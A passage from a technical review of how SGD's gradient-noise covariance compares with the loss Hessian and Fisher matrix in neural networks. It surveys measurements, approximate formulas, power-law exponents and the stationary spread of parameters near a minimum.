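Thomas and colleagues computed C, F and H exactly for five kinds of classifier: logistic regression, fully connected networks with one and two hidden layers, and two small convolutional networks. To make this feasible, they converted images from the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN datasets to greyscale and shrank them to 7 × 7 pixels. With images this small, the network with one hidden layer has about 4,200 parameters. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of training examples, trained for 750,000 steps and compared the matrices every 75,000 steps.

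At the start of training, H was aligned with neither C nor F. The cosine similarity of all three pairs quickly became very high, much higher than that of two random low-rank matrices. F and H also had nearly the same trace, while C had a larger one. Thomas and colleagues summarise that C is roughly proportional to F, and F is close to H. The early mismatch between F and H is expected because residuals are large before training.

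The larger trace of C is more surprising, because a network that memorises its training labels should have a C much smaller than H. The most likely explanation is confident mistakes, since each adds far more to C than to H and a few can outweigh many well-fitted examples. Tiny greyscale images make such mistakes more common. Thomas and colleagues also found that C and F could be far apart in Frobenius norm even when the training loss was low, which fits their warning that the loss is a poor predictor of the mismatch.

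Xie and colleagues compared C and H for a three-layer fully connected network on MNIST, once with random initial weights and once after training. They expressed both matrices in H's eigenbasis and plotted the entries of C against those of H, for entries of H between 0.0001 and 0.5. H is diagonal in this basis, so its off-diagonal entries are zero apart from numerical error and should fall outside that range. The plot therefore effectively compares the matrices direction by direction, leaving out the flattest directions, the very steepest and any with negative curvature. In the trained network the correlation between the entries reached 0.999, and Xie and colleagues note that the match was especially good in the flatter directions. In the random network the relation still held approximately.

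A correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it can't distinguish C = H from C = 4H. Xie and colleagues found C ≈ 1.004H for Avila, a dataset for identifying the scribes of a medieval Bible, once the factor 1/B in their definition of C is removed. They also plotted the MNIST matrices in the original coordinates, for entries of H between −0.03 and 0.03. The relation was still visible in this plot, which does include off-diagonal entries.

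These results differ from those of Thomas and colleagues in two respects. First, Xie and colleagues found C and H equal in scale, whereas Thomas and colleagues found C larger. The Avila result may owe a lot to the task, which Xie and colleagues reduced to two classes. Their other Avila experiments used networks with only ten hidden neurons, and a network that small probably can't memorise the labels. It keeps making about as many mistakes as its probabilities imply, as the likelihood argument requires. Second, Xie and colleagues found a match at random weights, which the plotted range could account for. Restricting the plot to moderate positive curvatures removes much of what separates H from G early in training.

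### Larger networks, one direction at a time

In larger networks, researchers can compare the two matrices only along selected directions. In *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) needed such a comparison for their noisy quadratic model, which represents neural network training as SGD on a quadratic loss with a fixed noise covariance. They assume C and H share their eigenvectors, so each direction evolves independently, with its own curvature and noise variance. They call this assumption nontrivial and make it for tractability. The model's behaviour depends on C and H, so they based their choice of the two partly on measurements. For example, they gave H the eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which closely match the estimated spectrum of a convolutional network.

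*Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) describes a comparison of the two matrices in a basis that includes directions of both high and low curvature. The gradient variance matched the curvature closely for a convolutional image network and reasonably well for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. This is stronger evidence than a cosine similarity because it also covers directions of low curvature. The noisy quadratic model also correctly predicted that momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, speeds up training only at larger batch sizes. This supports the model as a whole but is weak evidence that the two matrices share eigenvectors.

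Kühn and Rosenow tested whether C is proportional to H without computing C. They trained LeNet, a convolutional network with about 137,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10 until it classified every training image correctly, and then recorded another 20,000 steps. They measured the variance of the update steps along each of the 5,000 steepest eigenvectors of H. In their theory, when the learning rate is small, this variance is proportional to the variance of the gradient noise in the same direction, by a factor that doesn't depend on the curvature. The step variance should therefore scale with curvature in the same way as the noise variance.

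The step variance grew as the curvature to the power 1.066, compared with a power of 1 for exact proportionality. At this exponent, two directions whose curvatures differ by a factor of 100 have step variances that differ by a factor of about 136. Kühn and Rosenow attribute the discrepancy to small deviations from C ∝ H, and they report similar results for a ResNet, a more modern image network. The exponent does not depend on the overall scale of C, so the result is compatible with C being far smaller than H, as expected once the network has fitted every training label.

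The 5,000 directions are fewer than 4% of the total. Kühn and Rosenow removed the components of the trained weights along H's steepest eigenvectors and measured accuracy on test images. Removing 5,000 components reduced accuracy from 63% to 44%, and removing about 2,000 more reduced it to 10%, the level of random guessing. Directions beyond the measured range therefore affect the network's predictions, though they would have almost no effect on a cosine between C and H.

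### Why the main directions coincide in classifiers

The likelihood argument can't explain alignment in networks that violate its conditions, but the way classifiers compute their loss can. A classifier with K classes produces K logits, f₁ to f_K, for each input and converts them into probabilities p₁ to p_K. For an example of class c, let a_k be the gradient of logit k minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. The example then contributes Σ_k p_k a_k a_kᵀ to G, and its loss gradient is −a_c. By definition Σ_k p_k a_k = 0, so

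g = −a_c = (1/p_c) Σ_{k≠c} p_k a_k

Every loss gradient is thus a sum, with positive weights, of the wrong-class vectors that also make up G.

Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, scaled each of these vectors by √p_k and averaged them over all examples with the same true class c and wrong class k. In trained networks, the averages for each true class lie close together, whatever the wrong class, and far from those of other true classes. With ten classes this gives ten tight clusters, and Papyan found that the outer products of the cluster centres account for the ten largest eigenvalues of G to within a small margin. He checked this on several datasets and architectures. In two large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in many categories, the vectors first grouped by wrong class, then switched to grouping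 by true class after about 10 epochs (passes through the data) in one network and about 18 in the other.

These eigenvalues are also the largest ones of H. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) separates H into G and a remainder, and finds no outliers (eigenvalues that stand apart from the rest) in the remainder. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) describes the typical spectrum as one isolated large eigenvalue, then K − 1 smaller ones, then about K² that are smaller still, and finally the bulk. With ten classes (K = 10), about 100 directions stand out from the bulk in a network that may have millions.

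Papyan explains the large eigenvalues of H without comparing H with C, but the formula for g connects them. If the wrong-class vectors of all the examples in a class point roughly the same way, so do the examples' gradients, because the weights in the sum are positive. C subtracts only the overall mean gradient, which is zero at a minimum, so it keeps the differences between classes. The eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues should therefore lie mostly in the space spanned by the class centres, where H also has its largest eigenvalues. This fits an earlier observation by Gur-Ari and colleagues, which Papyan cites, that SGD's gradients lie in a small space spanned by the top K or so eigenvectors of H.

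The match can't be complete even in the directions of H's K largest eigenvalues. At a minimum of the loss, the average gradients of the K classes, weighted by class size, add up to zero, so they span at most K − 1 directions and can't account for all K. Any noise in the remaining direction has to come from variation within classes.

The two matrices can also share directions without having proportional eigenvalues. As in the one-logit model, an example on which the network gives the wrong classes a small total probability ε contributes to G in proportion to ε but to C in proportion to ε². If two classes have logit gradients of similar size, but ε is typically 0.1 in one class and 0.01 in the other, then H is about 10 times larger along the first class's direction than along the second's, while C is about 100 times larger. Zhang, Yang and Tu report a superlinear relation of this kind, with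 noise rising faster than curvature.

Class structure also explains little about the bulk. According to Papyan, most of the bulk comes from the remainder H − G, which contains the second derivatives of the logits. C contains no such derivatives, so class structure gives no reason to expect C to match H in the bulk.

### Two measurements from 2026

In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) report the highest agreement of any of these studies, but their test is one of the weakest. They trained a three-layer network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using SGD and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. Partway through training, they estimated each parameter's noise variance from 200 batches and compared these variances with the diagonal of F. The cosine similarity was 1.000 on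 MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 0.997 for SGD and 0.992 for Adam, and the lowest value in any run was 0.984.

They compared C with F, not H, and used only the diagonals in the original coordinates. Their sharpness figures are a further reason for caution. For each run they report Tr H and a rescaled version, which divides each diagonal entry of H by the matching entry of F plus a small constant. On MNIST the rescaled version is about 500 times Tr H for every batch size, although Tr H varies by a factor of nearly 200. This would happen if the denominator were close to 0.002 for nearly all the parameters that contribute to the sum, either because the estimated entries of F hardly vary or because the constant is much larger than they are. If the entries within each diagonal are nearly equal, the cosine between the two diagonals is near 1 whatever the relation between the matrices.

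Their test of scale is also hard to interpret. They compare the covariance of the batch gradient with (η/B)F, but at fixed parameters this covariance is C/B, which doesn't depend on the learning rate. Yet they report a relative error below 0.01 on MNIST for learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1. If C were equal to F, the error would be large at all these learning rates.

Ding, Quan and Tu (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models*, measured H itself in a very different kind of network, a diffusion model. Such a model learns to remove noise from corrupted images and can then generate new images from pure noise. They trained one on CIFAR-10 and selected subsets of about 1,000 parameters from its different types of layer. For each subset they computed the exact Hessian and the covariance of the batch gradients, then plotted noise variance against curvature along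 the Hessian's eigenvectors.

Across layers, the noise variance followed a power law in the curvature with an exponent of about 1. Within each layer, the exponent was smaller, so the flatter directions were noisier than proportionality would predict. This is the opposite of the superlinear pattern in classifiers. Combining the layers brings the exponent closer to 1 because layers whose parameters strongly affect the output tend to have both larger gradients and larger curvatures. The traces of C and H both fell during training.

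Ding and colleagues also derive a link between the two matrices that doesn't depend on the architecture. For each path from a clean image to pure noise, let s be the logarithm of the path's probability density under the noising process, divided by its density under the learned reverse process. The average of e^(−s) is then 1, because the densities of the reverse process integrate to one. The Fisher identity relies on the same fact about probabilities. Expanding the logarithm of this average gives

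mean(s) = ½ Var(s) + higher-order terms

and the mean of s is proportional to the training objective. Differentiating twice with respect to the parameters gives

∇² mean(s) = Cov(∇s) + Cov(s, ∇²s) + higher-order terms

The first term on the right is the gradient covariance over paths. (Ding and colleagues print an extra factor of ½ in front of both covariances, but the derivative of ½ Var(s) doesn't contain it.) The other terms vanish if the model is perfect, since s is then zero for every path. So the derivation, like the likelihood argument, depends on a form of realisability. The derivation also concerns noise over whole paths, whereas training noise comes from individual examples. Ding and colleagues argue that the two are positively and linearly related.

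### From small networks to large ones

The alignment of the two matrices' steepest directions is the finding most likely to hold in larger classifiers. It appears in the full matrices of networks with a few thousand parameters, and Papyan found that large networks trained on ImageNet have the class structure that would produce it. Zhu and colleagues' condition on the noise along the steepest direction requires little more than this alignment.

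The scale of C relative to H varies between networks. Some measurements have found C larger than H and others have found them equal, and C should fall far below H when a network memorises its labels. A derivation that sets C = H with no free constant therefore needs a measurement from the network it is applied to. The match in the flat directions is poorly tested, because the cosine that Thomas and colleagues report hardly depends on them and Kühn and Rosenow measured only the steepest 5,000 directions. In the diffusion model, the curvature of each 1,000-parameter subset is the curvature with all other parameters held fixed, and the subset's eigenvectors are generally not eigenvectors of the full Hessian.

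Language models differ from image classifiers in ways that could affect even the alignment. Their classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), often tens of thousands of them. With K = 50,000, the typical spectrum would have K² = 2.5 billion smaller outliers, more than the number of parameters in many models. Token frequencies are also very uneven, whereas the classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are roughly equal in size. The transformer that Zhang, Li and colleagues examined is the closest of these tests to a modern language model, and its match was looser than that of the convolutional network. H and C could also be compared in language models by measuring how much the gradients of individual text samples vary along the chosen vectors that Granziol and Juarev multiply by H.

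## Formulas that replace equality

In trained networks, C and H share their main directions, but the ratio of their sizes varies between networks. A formula that replaces C = H has to account for that ratio. With squared error, the ratio depends on the size of the network's errors. With cross-entropy, it also depends on how much curvature each training example contributes.

### Squared error with one output

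Suppose the network has a single output f, and let r = f − y be the residual on one example. The loss on that example is ½r², its gradient is r∇f, and its Hessian is ∇f∇fᵀ + r∇²f. Averaging over the training set gives

U = (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ² ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ

H = (1/N) Σᵢ (∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + rᵢ∇²fᵢ)

At a minimum, U equals C. Both averages contain ∇f∇fᵀ, but U weights it by the squared residual, whose average is 2L. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, get from U to H with two approximations. They assume that r² is uncorrelated with ∇f∇fᵀ across examples, so that the average of the product is the product of the averages. This gives U ≈ 2LG, because G is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ here. They call it the decoupling approximation. They then drop the terms r∇²f, which makes G ≈ H, and arrive at

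C ≈ 2L H

In this formula, L is the loss at the current parameters, while H is the Hessian at the minimum. As SGD moves around a valley, the noise therefore changes in strength but keeps the same shape. If the residuals are typically 0.1, then L = 0.005 and C ≈ 0.01H. If more training reduces them to 0.01, C drops to 0.0001H, though H hardly changes. The factor 2L also has units of loss, as the constant relating C to H must.

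Decoupling fails when the badly fitted examples are concentrated in particular directions. The earlier regression has curvatures 10 and 1 and label-noise variances 1 and 4 on its two axes. If half of the examples lie on each axis, the average squared residual is 2.5, so the formula gives gradient-noise variances of 25 and 2.5. The true values are 10 and 4.

Mori and colleagues expect decoupling to hold in large networks, where ∇f behaves like a random vector. They tested it on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained to tell odd from even digits on 10,000 MNIST images. At the start of training, after 50 epochs and after 500, the exact average of ℓ∇f∇fᵀ had almost the same distribution of eigenvalues as its decoupled version, apart from extremely small eigenvalues. They did not compare eigenvectors, which could still differ between the two matrices.

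They also tracked the total noise, Tr C, in a fully connected network trained on clothing images and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Late in training it fell roughly in proportion to the loss, but early on it did not, which they attribute to changes in the average of |∇f|². They multiplied the noise by a constant to line it up with the loss, so the experiment supports the proportionality but not the factor of 2.

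### The part of H that the formula drops

The second approximation is reasonable for the large eigenvalues of H, since Papyan found no outliers in H − G, but it is weaker elsewhere. Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Noise of Machine Learning Type*, points out that C resembles only the first part of L times H, and that the part containing ∇²f may matter when the network's output is strongly non-linear in its parameters.

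For example, if a network has two weights, a and b, and its output ab has a target of 1, every point on the curve ab = 1 is a minimum with zero loss. Near the curve, at a = b = 1.005, the residual is 0.01 and the eigenvalues of H are about 2.03 and −0.01, while those of G are 2.02 and 0. H has a negative eigenvalue wherever ab is greater than 1, however close the point is to the curve.

Wojtowytsch gives the general reason why a covariance can't match H everywhere near the minima. If a function is convex, meaning that it never curves downward, every point on the straight line between two of its minima is also a minimum. In a network with more parameters than data points, the zero-loss solutions generally form a curved surface, so the loss can't be convex around them. H therefore has negative eigenvalues at some nearby points, and a covariance has none. C ≈ 2LG avoids this problem, and C ≈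 2LH is best read as a statement about the steep directions.

### Several outputs

A network with K outputs has a vector of residuals, e, for each example. Let J be the matrix whose K rows are the gradients of the outputs. The loss gradient is then Jᵀe, and

U = average of Jᵀ e eᵀ J

G = average of JᵀJ

If eeᵀ is unrelated to J, it can be replaced by its average over the data, V, the residual covariance. Near a minimum this gives

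C ≈ average of JᵀVJ

Xu and colleagues derive the trace of this expression for a well-trained network whose remaining residuals are zero-mean label noise independent of the input. The noise covariance affects C but not H, so the two can differ in shape as well as size.

If the residuals are uncorrelated across outputs and all have variance σ², then V = σ²I and C = σ²G. The loss sums over the K outputs, so 2L = Kσ² and C = (2L/K)G. With ten outputs, using 2L as the factor would overstate the noise tenfold.

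Unequal residual variances break the proportionality. Suppose two outputs depend on separate parameters, with a curvature of 1 in each, and their residual variances are 1 and 0.01. The gradient noise then has 100 times the variance along one direction as along the other, despite the equal curvature. Such imbalances could be large in language models. Xu and colleagues note that common words such as "the" are easy to predict, while nouns and verbs are much harder.

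The imbalance also limits how far the shapes of C and G can differ. For any direction v,

λ_min(V) vᵀGv ≤ vᵀCv ≤ λ_max(V) vᵀGv

where λ_min(V) and λ_max(V) are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of V. Xu and colleagues prove the version for traces, although they print it with the two traces swapped. The inequality guarantees Zhu and colleagues' condition on the noise along the steepest direction, with a = λ_min(V)/λ_max(V), wherever G ≈ H. If the variances differ by a factor of 100, the guaranteed a is only 0.01. The same imbalance leads SGD to sharper minima in the linear networks that Xu and colleagues study.

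The likelihood argument fits the same pattern. For cross-entropy, G is the average of JᵀΛJ, where Λ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits, and the residual e is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. If labels follow the model's probabilities, eeᵀ averages to Λ for each input, so C = G. Otherwise, the mismatch between eeᵀ and Λ determines how C differs from G.

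### Constant label noise and weight decay

As in the earlier regression example, label noise with the same variance σ² for every input makes C = σ²H at the true parameters, given unlimited data. Ziyin and colleagues also work out C away from that point, for normally distributed inputs. For a displacement δ from the true parameters, their result amounts to

C = (σ² + δᵀHδ) H + ggᵀ

The bracket is 2L, so the loss-weighted formula is correct except that it omits ggᵀ, which adds noise only along the mean gradient g = Hδ. Setting C = H would leave out the bracket and, with a label-noise variance of 0.01, overstate the noise at the minimum by a factor of 100.

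Weight decay spoils the proportionality even at the minimum. The penalty ½γ|θ|² does not change C at fixed parameters, but it does move the minimum. At the new minimum θ*, the gradient of the data loss L₀ no longer vanishes. It equals −γθ*, which exactly balances the pull of the penalty. The centred covariance subtracts the outer product of this gradient, so Ziyin and colleagues obtain

C ≈ 2L₀H₀ − γ²θ*θ*ᵀ

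where H₀ is the Hessian of the data loss. The last term is a matrix of rank one, which means that it affects only the direction of θ*. C is therefore not proportional to H₀. Nor is it proportional to the full Hessian, H₀ + γI.

The derivation assumes that every example has nearly the same loss. Zhu and colleagues enforced the same condition in their alignment proof by clipping the output. This strong assumption affects the sign of the correction. Ziyin and colleagues calculate C exactly for linear regression with weight decay and normally distributed inputs, and the rank-one term in their result has a plus sign. They say that the two results agree, but the signs differ.

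A model with one weight shows where the sign comes from. Let y = 1.1x with no label noise, let the inputs have variance 1, and set γ = 0.1. The minimum is at θ* = 1, so the residual is −0.1x and the per-example gradient is −0.1x². Here 2L₀H₀ and γ²θ*² are both 0.01, so the general formula gives C = 0. This is correct if x is always +1 or −1, because every example then has the same gradient. If x is normally distributed, x² has variance 2 and C is 0.02, which is the sum of the two terms. In that case, examples with large inputs have both large residuals and large output gradients, a link that decoupling ignores.

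The sign of the correction matters less in a large model. With 1,000 equally curved directions and no label noise, the correction contributes a thousandth of Tr C, but in the direction of θ* it is as large as the main term.

### Squared curvature near an interpolating minimum

The formulas so far start from the residuals. Another approach starts from the per-example Hessians, hᵢ, and doesn't require squared error. Suppose every example is fitted exactly at θ*, so that every per-example gradient is zero there. After a small displacement δ, the gradient on example i is about hᵢδ, and

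U ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢ δδᵀ hᵢ

If SGD is equally likely to be displaced in any direction, with variance s² per parameter, averaging over displacements turns this into s² times the average of hᵢ². The noise then depends on the average squared curvature, while H is the average curvature. Suppose half of the examples have curvature 2 along one direction and the rest have curvature 0, while every example has curvature 1 along another direction. H is 1 in both directions, but the average of hᵢ² is 2 in the first and 1 in the second.

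For squared error with one output, this agrees with the loss-weighted formula. The per-example Hessian hᵢ at θ* is ∇f∇fᵀ, whose square is |∇f|²∇f∇fᵀ. If |∇f|² is about the same for all examples, the average of hᵢ² is about (Tr H)H. The average loss after a displacement is ½s² Tr H, so the noise is again about 2LH.

Zhang and colleagues object that this derivation applies only to interpolating minima. At an ordinary minimum, the per-example gradients are not individually zero, and close to the minimum they outweigh hᵢδ. The derivation also requires the distribution of SGD's displacements. Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the gradients of two similar examples at the same parameters, so that most of the gradient the two examples share cancels.

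### Activity–weight duality

The method treats one fully connected layer at a time. The layer multiplies its input vector a, called the activity, by a weight matrix W. The derivation has five steps.

1. Draw two batches and take the difference between their average gradients. For independent batches, the covariance of this difference is twice the covariance of one batch's gradient, so half of it gives C/B.

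2. Pair each example in one batch with an example of the same class in the other, choosing the pairs that make the activities as close as possible overall. Call the difference in activity within a pair Δa.

3. Replace the change in activity by a change in weights. Many matrices ΔW satisfy (W + ΔW)a = W(a + Δa), and the smallest is ΔW = (WΔa)aᵀ/|a|². With this change, the later layers receive the same signal from the first example as they would from its partner with the original weights. Feng, Zhang and Tu introduced this exchange in 2023 as activity–weight duality.

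4. Expand the gradient. The partner's loss at the original weights equals the first example's loss at the shifted weights, so the difference between their gradients is approximately hᵢΔw, where Δw is ΔW written as a vector.

5. Assume that Δw has the same variance σ_w² along every eigenvector of hᵢ, and that the contributions of different pairs are independent. The noise is then

C ≈ (σ_w²/2) × average of hᵢ²

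As an example of the third step, take W = (1, 3) and a = (2, 0). Changing the activity by Δa = (0, 1) raises the layer's output from 2 to 5. Changing the weights by ΔW = (1.5, 0) and leaving the activity alone also gives 5.

The approximation in the fourth step requires Δa to be small compared with a, and each example's gradient to be small compared with the size of hᵢ times the size of the weights. Zhang and colleagues checked the neglected terms late in training and found them small, both in total and along individual eigenvectors of H. Assuming equal variance in all directions is milder than it seems, because the loss depends on W only through Wa. An example therefore has curvature only for weight changes along its own activity, and ΔW also lies along that activity.

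Although the method is described as "loss-agnostic", its pairing of examples further limits where it applies. The duality holds only when both examples have the same label. In a regression with noisy labels, two examples with identical inputs but different labels have Δa = 0, so the formula gives zero noise even though their gradients differ. The method also needs batches with equal numbers from each class, because ordinary random batches vary in class composition, which adds noise whenever the classes have different average gradients. The account is therefore best suited to classifiers that already fit their training labels.

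### Bounds on the noise and the measured exponents

Let vᵢ be an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λᵢ, and let cᵢ = vᵢᵀCvᵢ be the noise variance along it. Zhang and colleagues use the squared-curvature formula to prove that

(σ_w²/2) λᵢ² ≤ cᵢ ≤ (σ_w²/2) κ_max λᵢ

where κ_max is the largest eigenvalue of any per-example Hessian. The lower bound holds because the average of a square is at least the square of the average. For the upper bound, every eigenvalue of every hᵢ must lie between 0 and κ_max, so that squaring it multiplies it by at most κ_max.

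If cᵢ follows a power law λᵢ^α all the way down to zero curvature, the bounds imply that α is between 1 and 2. Zhang and colleagues write this exponent as γ. An exponent of 1, which means that noise is proportional to curvature, arises when the size of an example's curvature is unrelated to its direction. An exponent of 2 arises when all examples share the eigenvectors of H and the spread of their curvatures along each eigenvector is proportional to their average.

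They tested the power law on fully connected and convolutional classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 3, 6 or 10 classes and four runs of each setting. In each network they computed C and H for one weight matrix with about 2,500 entries, and fitted a straight line to log cᵢ against log λᵢ. The fits cover between 200 and 1,500 of the steepest directions, and R² exceeded 0.99 over the top 1,000. The table gives the range of average exponents across the three class counts.

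| Network | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.96–1.07 | 1.14–1.22 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.98–1.03 | 1.31–1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1.00–1.12 | 1.27–1.51 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.00–1.04 | 1.08–1.10 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the cross-entropy exponents as reaching about 1.4, though the largest they measured is 1.51. At an exponent of 1.4, a direction with 100 times the curvature of another has about 630 times the noise variance. The squared-curvature formula reproduces the cross-entropy exponents closely, giving 1.47 for the largest. For squared error, its exponents are usually a few hundredths too high. Restoring some of the neglected gradient terms reduces the average gap from about 0.05 to about 0.03, although the gap widens in two of the twelve settings.

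C and H also have approximately the same eigenvectors. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues wrote C in the eigenbasis of H and scaled each off-diagonal entry by the matching diagonal entries. The scaled entries had an average size of 0.066 for the top 100 directions, against about 0.2 for a randomly rotated copy of C. A more standard test multiplies the matrices in both orders and measures the difference, which is zero if they share all their eigenvectors. The results of this test were less favourable, and C sometimes scored worse than its rotated copy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the test magnifying entries that link steep directions to flat ones.

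### Why cross-entropy differs

To find out why cross-entropy gives larger exponents, Zhang and colleagues edited the per-example Hessians and recomputed C and H from them. Each example's largest eigenvalue dominated, and shrinking all the others by a factor of 100,000 barely changed either matrix. They then set the largest eigenvalue of each of the most strongly curved examples to the mean across those examples, and suppressed the remaining examples. This hardly changed the results for squared error, but in the cross-entropy network with an exponent of about 1.4, the exponent fell to about 1.

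The strongly curved examples in the cross-entropy network must therefore have pointed along particular eigenvectors of H. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why. One possible cause is that the network fits some classes worse than others. As in the earlier example of two classes with different error probabilities, the directions of badly fitted classes would then have more curvature and disproportionately more noise.

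With squared error on the raw outputs, the curvature of the loss is the same for every example, which removes this effect. But in their experiments, Zhang and colleagues converted the outputs to probabilities before computing the squared error, so the curvature still depended on the predictions. The squared-error networks also reached only about 95% training accuracy, compared with 100% for the cross-entropy networks, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the loss from the effect of a closer fit.

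### Limits of the power law

Each exponent applies to a single layer. In an MNIST network with four hidden layers of 50 units, Zhang and colleagues found an exponent of about 1.39 for the layer nearest the input and 1.11 for the one nearest the output. When they combined the layers, the points no longer followed a single power law. Layers have different exponents, and the joint Hessian has sizeable entries that couple one layer's weights to another's. The average of hᵢ² still tracked C in the combined network, so the squared-curvature formula held there.

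The theorem also constrains measured slopes less than it appears to, because its proof needs the power law to continue down to arbitrarily small curvature, while the fits cover a finite range. For two eigenvectors with curvatures of 0.1κ_max and 0.001κ_max, the bounds allow any slope between them from 0.5 to 2.5. Exponents such as 0.96 therefore don't contradict the theorem, and an exponent between 1 and 2 is only modest evidence for it. The diffusion model of Ding and colleagues has exponents below 1 inside individual layers, which is outside the range that Zhang and colleagues expect.

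The upper bound requires every per-example Hessian to be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. This can fail even at a minimum, because H can be positive semidefinite while some of the Hessians it averages are not. The condition holds almost everywhere for any single layer of the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, because their units are piecewise linear. The logits are therefore piecewise linear in that layer's weights, and cross-entropy is convex in the logits. The condition can fail when several layers vary at once, as in the network with output ab, where a and b act as successive layers.

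All the tests used small image classifiers, since per-example Hessians take a lot of computation. Batch size and learning rate also changed the exponent. Zhang and colleagues expect the relation to extend to transformers, with different exponents, but did not test this.

### What happens as the loss goes to zero

The formulas differ from C = H most clearly when a network fits its training data almost perfectly. For squared error, under the loss-weighted formula, C shrinks in proportion to L while H approaches a fixed matrix, so the ratio of C to H goes to zero. The formula that uses the residual covariance gives the same overall rate, but C can change by more than a scale factor if some outputs improve faster than others.

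The squared-curvature formula also gives a C that falls in proportion to L for squared error, even though hᵢ does not vanish, because σ_w² is not constant. The weight change Δw turns one example's output into its partner's, so it is small when both outputs are close to the same label. Its variance along the curved direction, σ_w², therefore shrinks with the squared residuals.

For cross-entropy, the rate depends on which examples contribute most of the loss. Mori and colleagues give a rough argument for the middle of training. If M of the N examples are badly fitted and the rest contribute almost nothing, both the loss and the noise are proportional to M/N. If M is large enough, these badly fitted examples also supply most of the curvature. Once every example is well fitted, with an error probability of about ε, the loss and the curvature are proportional to ε and the noise to ε².

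| Training regime | C | H | Ratio of C to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | ∝ L | constant | ∝ L |
| Cross-entropy, loss mostly from bad mistakes | ∝ L | ∝ L | constant |
| Cross-entropy, all examples well fitted | ∝ L² | ∝ L | ∝ L |

Mori and colleagues measured the noise in a fully connected and a convolutional network in both cross-entropy regimes. Tr C was roughly proportional to L in the middle of training, though less cleanly than for squared error, and to L² when the loss was very small. They did not measure H in these runs, so the last two columns are predictions.

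Weight decay stops the gradient noise from vanishing at the minimum. The penalty keeps the parameters away from the exact fit, so the data loss and the per-example gradients are generally nonzero there. In the one-weight model with normally distributed inputs, C is 0.02 at the minimum even though the labels contain no noise. Cutting γ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers C to about 0.00024, because C scales with γ² when the decay is weak.

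## How the noise spreads the parameters around one minimum

Gradient noise keeps SGD from settling exactly at a minimum. Each step pulls the parameters towards the lowest point and also pushes them in a random direction, and eventually the two effects balance. The resulting spread depends on both C and H, so measuring it indirectly tests the claim that they match. The spread also raises the training loss, and Jastrzębski and colleagues used the size of this increase to relate the learning rate and batch size to the flatness of the minimum.

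### The continuous-time description

One SGD step changes θ by −ηg plus noise with covariance η²C/B. If the steps are small, the path looks almost like a continuous curve, and a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes continuous motion with a random part, can approximate it. Let each step take a time η, so that k steps take t = kη. The equation is then

dθ = −g(θ) dt + √(η/B) C^(1/2) dW

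Here W is Brownian motion, so its changes over separate time intervals are independent and normally distributed, with variance equal to the length of the interval. Over a time η, the random term therefore has covariance η²C/B, the same as the noise in one SGD step. The equation depends on η and B only through the noise scale η/B.

Near a minimum, two more simplifications make the equation solvable. The loss is approximately quadratic, with Hessian H, and C hardly changes over the small region that the parameters visit. Let z be the displacement from the minimum along an eigenvector of H with curvature λ, and let c be the variance of the per-example gradients in that direction. Then

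dz = −λz dt + √(ηc/B) dW

The pull of the loss shrinks the average of z² at a rate of 2λ times its current value, and the noise adds to it at a constant rate of ηc/B. The two rates balance when

Var(z) = (η/B) c/(2λ)

With learning rate η, SGD takes roughly 1/(ηλ) steps to reach the stationary variance in a direction with curvature λ, so flat directions take much longer. At a learning rate of 0.1, a direction with curvature 10 takes about one step and a direction with curvature 0.0001 takes about 100,000.

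A displacement z raises the loss by ½λz². The average rise along this direction is therefore ½λ Var(z) = (η/4B)c, and the curvature has cancelled. Summing over all directions gives

average excess loss = (η/4B) Tr C

Jastrzębski and colleagues set C = H. The stationary variance is then η/(2B) in every direction, and the excess loss is (η/4B) Tr H.

### What the assumption C = H contributes

The table uses a loss with curvatures 10 and 0.1 in its two directions, with η = 0.1 and B = 10, so η/B = 0.01. It compares noise with covariance C = H to noise whose covariance has the same trace, 10.1, but is equally strong in both directions.

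| Noise | Variance along the steep direction | Variance along the flat direction | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = H | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.02525 |
| Equal in both directions | 0.002525 | 0.2525 | 0.02525 |

The spread along the flat direction differs by a factor of 50, but the stationary loss is the same. The loss depends on the noise only through Tr C, whatever the noise's directions, so assuming C = H only lets us replace Tr C with Tr H.

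The scale of C matters. If C = 0.01H, as in a squared-error network with a loss of 0.005, the variances are still equal in all directions, but they and the excess loss are 100 times smaller than if C = H. Equal variances therefore test only whether C is proportional to H. The loss formula also requires C and H to have equal traces.

The derivation also has an internal conflict. Jastrzębski and colleagues assume that the loss is zero at the minimum, because large networks can fit their training data completely. But C is zero at such a minimum, so C = H can hold there only if H is zero too. The equality makes more sense at a minimum where some loss remains.

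### Experiments on learning rate, batch size and curvature

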